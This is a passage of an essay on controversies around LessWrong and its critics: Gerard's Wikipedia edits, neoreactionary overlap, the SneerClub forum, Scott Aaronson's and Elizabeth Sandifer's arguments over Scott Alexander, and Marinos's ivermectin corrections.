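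Gerard later added two more citations, to the right-wing site Breitbart and the German newspaper *FAZ*. TracingWoodgrains guesses that both got the connection from Gerard's articles. When he asked, one of the two Breitbart writers couldn't remember and the other hadn't replied, while the *FAZ* told him its notes no longer existed. He may be right, but he has no proof. In 2019, a Wikipedia editor called PDVk similarly claimed that all the section's sources drew on RationalWiki or earlier versions of the Wikipedia page. That claim is too broad for the available evidence, since TracingWoodgrains himself calls TechCrunch's remark accurate and doesn't trace it to Gerard.

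Gerard had given a sort of answer on LessWrong in 2017, when he said that if the sources referred back to him, it meant he was an expert on the subject. Experts do get cited, and Wikipedia allows them to edit, but a reader who followed the footnote to Riggio's essay would not know that the person who added it had spent six months working on the book the essay discussed.

Deleting the survey did more harm than adding the essay, because the survey showed that neoreactionaries made up a very small part of the site. Without it, readers had Riggio's word "many" and no number to compare it with.

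People use Wikipedia to decide whether a site is worth their time. A LessWrong user called Ben read the Wikipedia page early on and concluded that LessWrong was mostly right but strangely fixated on the basilisk. One of Ben's friends decided that everybody there was an idiot, based on the basilisk alone.

### The ban

Wikipedia's editors eventually restricted Gerard because of his work on a different article. In June 2020 he became the most active editor of the page about Scott Alexander, whom the *New York Times* was about to profile, and he later boasted of how much material he had sent the reporter. Wikipedia tells editors to stay away from the biography of anyone with whom they have a serious dispute, on or off the site. When people raised this in 2021, Gerard denied any conflict of interest and asked them to prove one from his edits.

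Several editors sided with Gerard, and one argued that sanctions exist to prevent harm, not to punish. Wugapodes, an uninvolved administrator, then wrote a furious post calling the conflict "obvious to anyone with eyes". The editors voted to ban Gerard from editing about Alexander. TracingWoodgrains implies that the ban also kept him away from the LessWrong article, though he remained an administrator.

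The vote is good evidence that Gerard was too hostile to Alexander to edit his biography fairly. The editors were not voting on whether LessWrong had any link to neoreaction, and the section on that link was not removed.

### How many neoreactionaries there were

The claim of a link may be true even though it was badly sourced, and some of the best evidence on it comes from LessWrong's own annual reader survey. *2012 Survey Results* reports 1,195 responses, and *2014 Survey Results* reports 1,636 for 2013 and 1,503 for 2014. Users at one point quoted 3% as the share of neoreactionaries, and the survey that Gerard added to Wikipedia put it below 2%. In surveys of this size, 2% to 3% would be about 25 to 50 people.

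Sandifer argued in 2016 that even such a small share was disproportionate. She had a point, because hardly anybody was a neoreactionary. Alexander later put the whole movement at "a few hundred very online people". If there were 300 of them, and 25 to 50 answered LessWrong's survey, then between 8% and 17% of all neoreactionaries read the site. A fair number of neoreactionaries may therefore have been reading the rationalists, even though almost no rationalists were neoreactionaries. This calculation is rough, because Alexander was guessing and some people who tick a box on a survey have no other connection with a movement.

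It also does not explain why they were there. LessWrong attracted people who liked long arguments about unusual ideas, so it would probably have had more than its share of people from any small movement that started on blogs.

Some readers did come across neoreaction on LessWrong, though. In 2014 a user called Capla, who had discovered it there, asked its supporters to explain their views in a thread called *Neo-reactionaries, why are you neo-reactionary?*, which drew 621 comments. The user Toggle noticed that people who began by saying they weren't neoreactionaries seemed to outnumber those who were, and called the subject "catnip around here". Gerard commented that LessWrong had long been the only place to read neoreactionary material outside the movement's own tiny network of blogs. Another user, who was unsympathetic to the movement, had come across it only once outside LessWrong, in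 an article that a friend sent as a joke.

One commenter in the thread complained that LessWrong had "like ten" neoreactionaries in total, and that each discussion of neoreaction led more people to associate the site with it, which produced more discussion. The commenter was evidently Alexander, since a reply refers to him by his LessWrong username, Yvain. The surveys suggest that his count was too low, unless he meant only those who posted. But his explanation is plausible, and it doesn't depend on anything Gerard did. Hundreds of comments by people who mostly disagreed with neoreaction could easily make it look like one of the site's main interests.

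### Anissimov, Yarvin and the rationalists' replies

Anissimov is the strongest individual case for a link. He told TracingWoodgrains that he began volunteering for Yudkowsky's institute in about 2002, at nineteen, and started reading Yarvin around 2008 or 2009. He kept this quiet at work for fear of alienating his LessWrong friends, and spoke openly about his politics only after the institute let him go in 2012. He then founded a neoreactionary blog, *More Right*. Rationalists linked to it at first but soon distanced themselves because they found it too extreme.

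Anissimov said long afterwards that he had read Yarvin for several years while working at the institute, but had to hide it because the people around him would have disapproved. TracingWoodgrains concludes from this that Anissimov never really associated with the rationalists again. That is slightly overstated, because a user account in Anissimov's name posted in Capla's thread in 2014, telling people that they had misunderstood neoreaction by equating it with monarchy.

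Yarvin occasionally commented on Overcoming Bias, LessWrong's predecessor. But his blog was two years older than LessWrong, so Breitbart was wrong to claim that neoreaction grew out of comments on LessWrong. Yarvin wrote one post about LessWrong, in which he called the rationalists humourless servants of power and renamed the site "Less Wrongthink".

Yudkowsky wanted nothing to do with neoreactionaries, and advised people to block them and delete their comments. Alexander preferred to argue, and wrote a 30,000-word rebuttal. Ten years later, in *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*, he tentatively concluded that it hadn't been worth writing. Supporters of the movement assumed that he liked it because he was willing to discuss it, and commented on his blog for years. Its enemies assumed the same and harassed him.

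The rebuttal makes clear that Alexander was not a neoreactionary, but he confirms that neoreactionaries spent years in his comment section. That is enough to support Sandifer's claim that the two groups intersected, though it doesn't show whether he agreed with them.

In the same retrospective, Alexander calls neoreaction "stillborn". Neoreactionaries wanted competent elites to rule ordinary people, but Donald Trump won over conservatives by attacking elites. Young people who wanted an edgier conservatism joined the alt-right, which had better jokes. Putin's invasion of Ukraine made dictators look less competent than neoreactionaries had claimed. Yarvin stopped using the name and now praises democracy as a way to install a strong leader. Alexander may be right about neoreaction, but he hasn't shown that Yarvin doesn't matter, because a founder can find a larger audience after his movement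 fails.

He also explains what some "decent people" saw in neoreaction. Neoreactionaries had noticed that America used to build housing and infrastructure far more cheaply, and they blamed democracy. Alexander rejects the conclusion but thinks the observation was sound. He is pleased that others have since taken it up without the monarchism, such as campaigners for more housing and the "progress studies" movement, which studies why building has become harder. He says much the same of charter cities, in which a country hands some land to a company to develop under its own rules. He considers them close to Yarvin's original plan for a world of small competing states, but more ethical because people can choose whether to live there and the country still protects their rights.

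This suggests an overlap that a survey question about political labels would miss. People could find some of neoreaction's questions interesting, and even keep a few of its ideas, while rejecting its politics completely. Whether that counts as a link depends on what a critic is accusing them of.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where TracingWoodgrains also posted his article, thought he had understated the connection between rationalists and neoreactionaries. The commenter wrote that even if the two groups had once kept their distance, they no longer did, citing Manifest, a forecasting conference popular with rationalists, and the afterparty that Yarvin held for it. Yarvin hosted the party at his own house and didn't attend the conference, so we can infer little from it about what the organisers thought of him. It does show that by 2024, eight years after Sandifer wrote her book,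 some attendees of a rationalist event were happy to spend the evening with him.

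## SneerClub, Scott Alexander's prose and the dispute over mockery

Gerard also posts on the mocking forum SneerClub, which got its name from Yudkowsky. Before the forum existed, Yudkowsky had fallen out with Dark Lord Potter, a group of *Harry Potter* fans who preferred dark, adult fan fiction and disliked his. He explained their hostility with a general theory in a comment that LessWrong Wiki's *Sneer Club* reproduces.

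Yudkowsky used "Sneer Club" to mean a group of people who enjoy getting together to pick on a chosen target. When one of them lands what feels like a good hit, the others congratulate him, so he does it again. Yudkowsky expected this to attract people with "Dark Triad" traits, which psychologists define as narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. He thought this would happen even if the target was wrong. He doesn't believe in God, but he suspected that clubs for sneering at religious people fill up with bullies anyway. Once the members decide that they are funny and incisive, they look for new targets. His best guess was that RationalWiki had started by sneering at homeopathy and then moved on to everything else, including quantum physics and LessWrong.

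He was wrong about RationalWiki, whose founders were reacting to Conservapedia, an encyclopedia for conservative Christians. He also had no evidence about anybody's personality, and he marked most of the theory as guesswork. The part about rewards is more convincing because it doesn't assume that anyone is a psychopath. A forum will get more of whatever it upvotes, whether that is cruel jokes or clever contrarian arguments.

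### The forum that took the name

The LessWrong Wiki dates SneerClub to 2016, though a slogan on r/badphilosophy, a forum that mocks bad philosophy, describes it as "producing hatred of LessWrong and Yudkowsky since 2015". The founders seem to have come from that forum. Members recall that posts about Yudkowsky kept appearing on several forums for mocking bad scholarship, and that he wrote about too many subjects to fit neatly into any of them.

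The founders put his comment in the sidebar. Some LessWrong users took this as a confession that the members were bullies and proud of it. A SneerClub moderator told them it was sarcastic. That is surely right, since people who display an insult from someone they mock don't usually agree with it. One LessWrong user suspected that sarcastic bullying would feel much the same to the target as any other bullying.

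Members gave various reasons for joining. A former psychology student thought Yudkowsky took ideas from cognitive psychology, watered them down and gave them new names. A computer scientist was annoyed by what he had done to computer science. Several were Marxists, and many had once been fans of Alexander. One former fan still liked the rationalists' stated goals, but complained that Alexander's essays often start from something that isn't obviously true and then reason carefully from it to a reactionary conclusion. Readers could check that complaint against his posts, so at least some of the criticism on SneerClub has substance.

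SneerClub members mostly don't want to argue. The rules on awful.systems, the forum's other home, forbid debate unless it is amusing, and the moderators ban anyone who argues for race science. According to one notice, participants are there "to sneer, not to bicker". Many use the forum to vent, which they couldn't do if they had to defend each joke to an offended rationalist.

There is no sign that Sandifer was one of them. In the r/SneerClub thread on her 2022 interview, people praise her wit and call her "a gift and a treasure", as readers talk about a favourite author. The archived thread omits usernames, so she could have posted there unnoticed. Gerard evidently did post there, because Sandifer had told the interviewer that Gerard felt terrible about making the basilisk famous, and a commenter replied that he himself felt "0% terrible about this".

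One LessWrong user tried to get the two groups talking by asking each forum to explain, earnestly and without jargon, what it most wanted the other to understand. SneerClub removed the question. On LessWrong, one person replied that you might as well ask chimpanzees why they throw dung. Another suspected that most SneerClub members were raising their status by bullying anyone who looked vulnerable, but still tried to answer the question. This user explained that rationalists will look stupid for ignoring conventional wisdom if you think it is usually right, but that it has been embarrassingly wrong in every earlier age. A third user thought SneerClub understood LessWrong's view of the world perfectly well and simply rejected it, a possibility few of the others seriously considered.

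### Scott Aaronson's objection

SneerClub regularly targeted Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher. He complained in *Not the critic who counts* that its members take a sentence out of context and twist it to make the writer look like a right-wing villain. By his account, they did this to a Yudkowsky story in which one character remarks that another has no reason to be in the plot. They took the remark to mean that Yudkowsky sees no reason for people unlike himself to exist.

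Aaronson compared SneerClub with RoastMe, a forum where people post photographs of themselves and invite strangers to insult them. After reading enough of it, he realised that the strangers could insult anyone, however attractive or interesting, so the insults tell you very little about the person in the photograph. He thought the same was true of SneerClub, where he imagined somebody taking offence at the remark that it was a nice day. He found this liberating, because it meant there was no point in trying to appease its members.

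The argument applies to ideas as well as people. You can make almost any unfamiliar idea sound ridiculous, so doing so isn't evidence that the idea is false, and you have to look at the arguments to find out whether it is. Newcomb's problem and Roko's basilisk both sound silly in a one-sentence description, but philosophers still disagree about the first, while nearly everyone who has examined the second rejects it.

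Aaronson also complained that nobody on SneerClub ever put the mockery aside to ask whether machines much cleverer than humans are possible and what they would want. "That never happens," he wrote. It did happen at least once, later, when a newcomer who was thinking of going into AI safety politely asked why members thought the people working on human extinction risk were charlatans. One member answered seriously and at length that human intelligence may be a set of trade-offs and not something you can turn up, that a clever machine might still lack the materials and manpower to defeat us, and that the rationalists had made up their probabilities. The newcomer thanked them and started considering careers in global health instead.

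Eli Schiff, commenting on Aaronson's post, called it "incredibly anti-critical". He thought harsh criticism was central to the pursuit of knowledge, that critics needn't be constructive, and that sneering has a place for the same reason satire does. He added that you could call Aaronson's own post a sneer. Aaronson replied that he was fine with harsh criticism of ideas. He said the trouble with seriously critiquing a field is that its more thoughtful members become so keen to discuss the critique with you that you soon practically become one of them, as had happened to him with the rationalists. He meant this as a compliment to them, but it is also a decent reason for a hostile critic to avoid engaging with them.

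### The Culture War thread

SneerClub got much of its material from a Reddit forum where Alexander's readers discussed his blog. Alexander explained in *RIP Culture War Thread* (2019) that arguments about Trump, race and gender had begun to take over the forum, so the moderators moved them into one weekly thread that other people could avoid. The thread drew thousands of comments a week, some from white nationalists, and SneerClub used the worst comments against Alexander. In February 2019 he announced that he had asked the moderators to close the thread, and its participants moved to a new forum called TheMotte.

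In *De-sneering my life*, Aaronson congratulated Alexander on a decision that he and other friends had urged months before. He also announced that he had stopped reading SneerClub, as its members had begged him to. But he defended the thread. He had spent some hours reading it and found that people often answered the racist comments calmly instead of shouting them down, which he thought was rare on the internet and worth preserving.

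A commenter using the name "Sad anon" replied, "I know; I was one of the ones doing so!" Sad anon had argued with white nationalists there for over two years and had lost. The white nationalists had more people and unlimited time, and they were just as calm and just as good at gentle mockery. Other liberals left because they had better things to do, which left the remaining ones even more outnumbered. Eventually Sad anon gave up and started reading SneerClub for relief.

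Another commenter pointed to surveys in which most of the forum's users leaned left. Sad anon answered that a survey counts each user once, although a few people write most of the comments, and that Alexander's survey of his blog's readers showed a right-wing majority among frequent commenters. The other survey used the Political Compass, a quiz notorious for placing nearly everyone on the libertarian left. A random sample of comments wouldn't help either, because most comments weren't about race. Sad anon then linked to a defence of a white nationalist slogan that had received glowing praise and hardly any counterargument. Sad anon admitted to cherry-picking these links, but the objections to the surveys are good.

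The best case for refusing to debate is that a debate can give a bad position undeserved credibility, especially if its supporters outnumber its opponents and an admired host describes the result as balanced. Sad anon compared this to a popular blogger recommending a climate denial site for its wonderful diversity of opinion. This doesn't show that ridicule works any better, and Sad anon was willing to believe that it doesn't.

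Aaronson was sure that sneering doesn't work. He argued that decent people in the 1930s had sneered at Hitler and refused to engage with him, that Americans had done the same with Trump, and that this had failed both times. But conservative politicians did engage with Hitler, to the point of making him chancellor, and Trump's opponents spent much of 2016 explaining what was wrong with his policies. So neither case is good evidence of what would have happened if opponents had replaced some of their mockery with argument.

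### The *New York Times* and "The Beigeness"

In the summer of 2020, Alexander took down *Slate Star Codex* because Cade Metz, a *New York Times* reporter, would not promise to leave Alexander's real name out of an article. Gerard was sending Metz material at the time. Alexander later published the name himself, and the article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", came out in February 2021.

Metz wrote that Alexander had aligned himself in one post with Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, and had noted in another that Murray thinks black people are genetically less intelligent than white people. Alexander objected that he had agreed with Murray about poverty. Neither of Metz's statements establishes Alexander's own view of race, but a reader who sees them together will probably infer one.

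People also disagreed about how to read Alexander. After the takedown he thanked those who had supported him, and joked that the supporters of Gamergate had mishandled an argument over a game review so badly that the UN General Assembly condemned them. He added that he was humbled by their support. In a MetaFilter discussion, *The New York Times vs. Slate Star Codex* (2021), one commenter took him at his word and had "questions" about anyone who would be humbled by such people, while another thought he was being sarcastic. A commenter in the same discussion recommended a thread by Sandifer about the affair.

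Sandifer's main attack on Scott Alexander's writing is "The Beigeness, or How to Kill People with Bad Writing". *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* (2024), a post on the Miniver blog, quotes its thesis. She thinks Alexander makes his readers feel that they are considering serious issues at length, although he says very little at any given moment. In her view, he offers "a litany of small bullshits", weak arguments that add up to something banal at best and destructive at worst, and he deliberately spreads them so thinly that readers can't easily point to the one that does the damage.

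Alexander's 2019 Reddit comment, which the Miniver post also reproduces, shows how far this description fits. Neoreactionaries believe that a left-wing establishment they call the Cathedral controls public opinion, and somebody had evidently suggested that capitalism controls it instead. Alexander replied that the Cathedral was at least a good conspiracy theory, because it explained something real. He compared a theory about why everybody is biased in favour of capitalism to a theory about who assassinated Obama. As evidence, he said that Trump had won by promising tariffs and immigration limits that no business wanted, that Bernie Sanders had recently led the betting for the Democratic nomination, and that the richest people spend most of their time apologising.

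The comparison is funny, but the evidence is poor. Businesses can lose an argument about tariffs and win most of the others, and plenty of rich people never apologise for anything. So Sandifer has a point about weak arguments made in a reasonable tone. But Alexander doesn't hide his conclusion, since he says plainly that capitalism isn't in control of the narrative. He is more evasive later, where he is "tempted" to take the extreme position that money is only a weak brake on power, which lets him raise the idea without committing to defend it. An offhand Reddit comment is a weaker test than one of his essays.

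Sandifer's claim about intention is harder to support. The Miniver post quotes Alexander's remark that a blog post takes him a couple of hours and that he can't see why writing should be slower than talking. The blogger treats this as an admission of carelessness. The remark also suggests an innocent reason for the length, because someone who writes about as fast as he talks will ramble without planning to bury anything.

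Alexander has warned writers against hiding their real subject. In *Half A Month Of Consolation Writing Advice*, he describes asking a pupil to cut a paragraph that had nothing to do with the rest of an essay. The pupil refused, awkwardly admitting that the paragraph was the point of the essay. Alexander calls this "microdishonesty" and thinks it makes prose awkward and unclear. He could still do it himself, but he evidently doesn't recommend it. The American Conservative's *On Writing Around Censors* blames a censorious society for such habits, using the *Times*'s treatment of Alexander as its example. It argues that people who are afraid to say what they mean find it easier to think evasively than to think clearly and write evasively. If that applies to Alexander, Sandifer could be right about his prose but wrong about why he writes that way.

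Sandifer has also stated her case against Alexander in three parts, which the Miniver post quotes. She says that he came from a community of hobbyists who reinvent academic subjects and repeat well-known mistakes, that he belongs to a part of it seduced by pseudoscience about race, and that his blog created a community where white nationalists can easily recruit, which he "cannot plausibly claim ignorance of". Sad anon's experience supports some of the last claim. On the second, Sandifer at first allowed that Alexander might be the innocent speculator he appears to be. By 2022 she no longer did, and told Current Affairs that she "absolutely" believed he was a racist authoritarian. An analysis of his prose style can't settle whether he is right about race and intelligence, which depends on evidence.

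### Older quarrels and checkable mistakes

Much of this repeats arguments that left-wing and literary critics have had with Silicon Valley since the 1990s. SneerClub members recommend "The Californian Ideology", an essay by Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron about the technology industry's mixture of hippie ideals and free-market economics. They also like the philosopher John Gray, who connects the hope of merging with machines to the Christian belief that history is heading towards redemption. The comparison is interesting, but people can expect the end of the world for religious reasons and still be right about a particular machine. Asterisk's *rat traps* treats rationalist blogging as a literary genre and complains that an assessment of it is long overdue. Sandifer's essay is such an assessment, though a hostile one.

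Some of Alexander's critics have simply checked what he wrote. The blogger Kevin Drum, whom the Miniver post quotes, noticed that Alexander had described the US Food and Drug Administration as usually carrying out its mandate well. That is hard to reconcile with his statement elsewhere that it does stupid and destructive things "every single hour of every single day".

Alexandros Marinos counted 98 errors and misrepresentations in a long article by Alexander on ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that some people promoted as a Covid treatment. In a later reply to Marinos, Alexander used a graph that appeared to cover all 48 studies reporting deaths but included only 14. Marinos told him about this and found the graph unchanged more than a year later. Alexander had also claimed that Israeli researchers hid their main result, probably because it was negative. The result was positive, and they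 had reported it in their abstract. Alexander withdrew the accusation, but Marinos says it took him almost a year to get that correction.

Large trials have since found little or no benefit from ivermectin, so Alexander was right about the drug, even though he was wrong about some of the people who studied it and unfair to them. Marinos concluded that Alexander wasn't interested in facts and that people should read him as fiction. But Alexander keeps a public list of his mistakes, where he credits Marinos with finding several.
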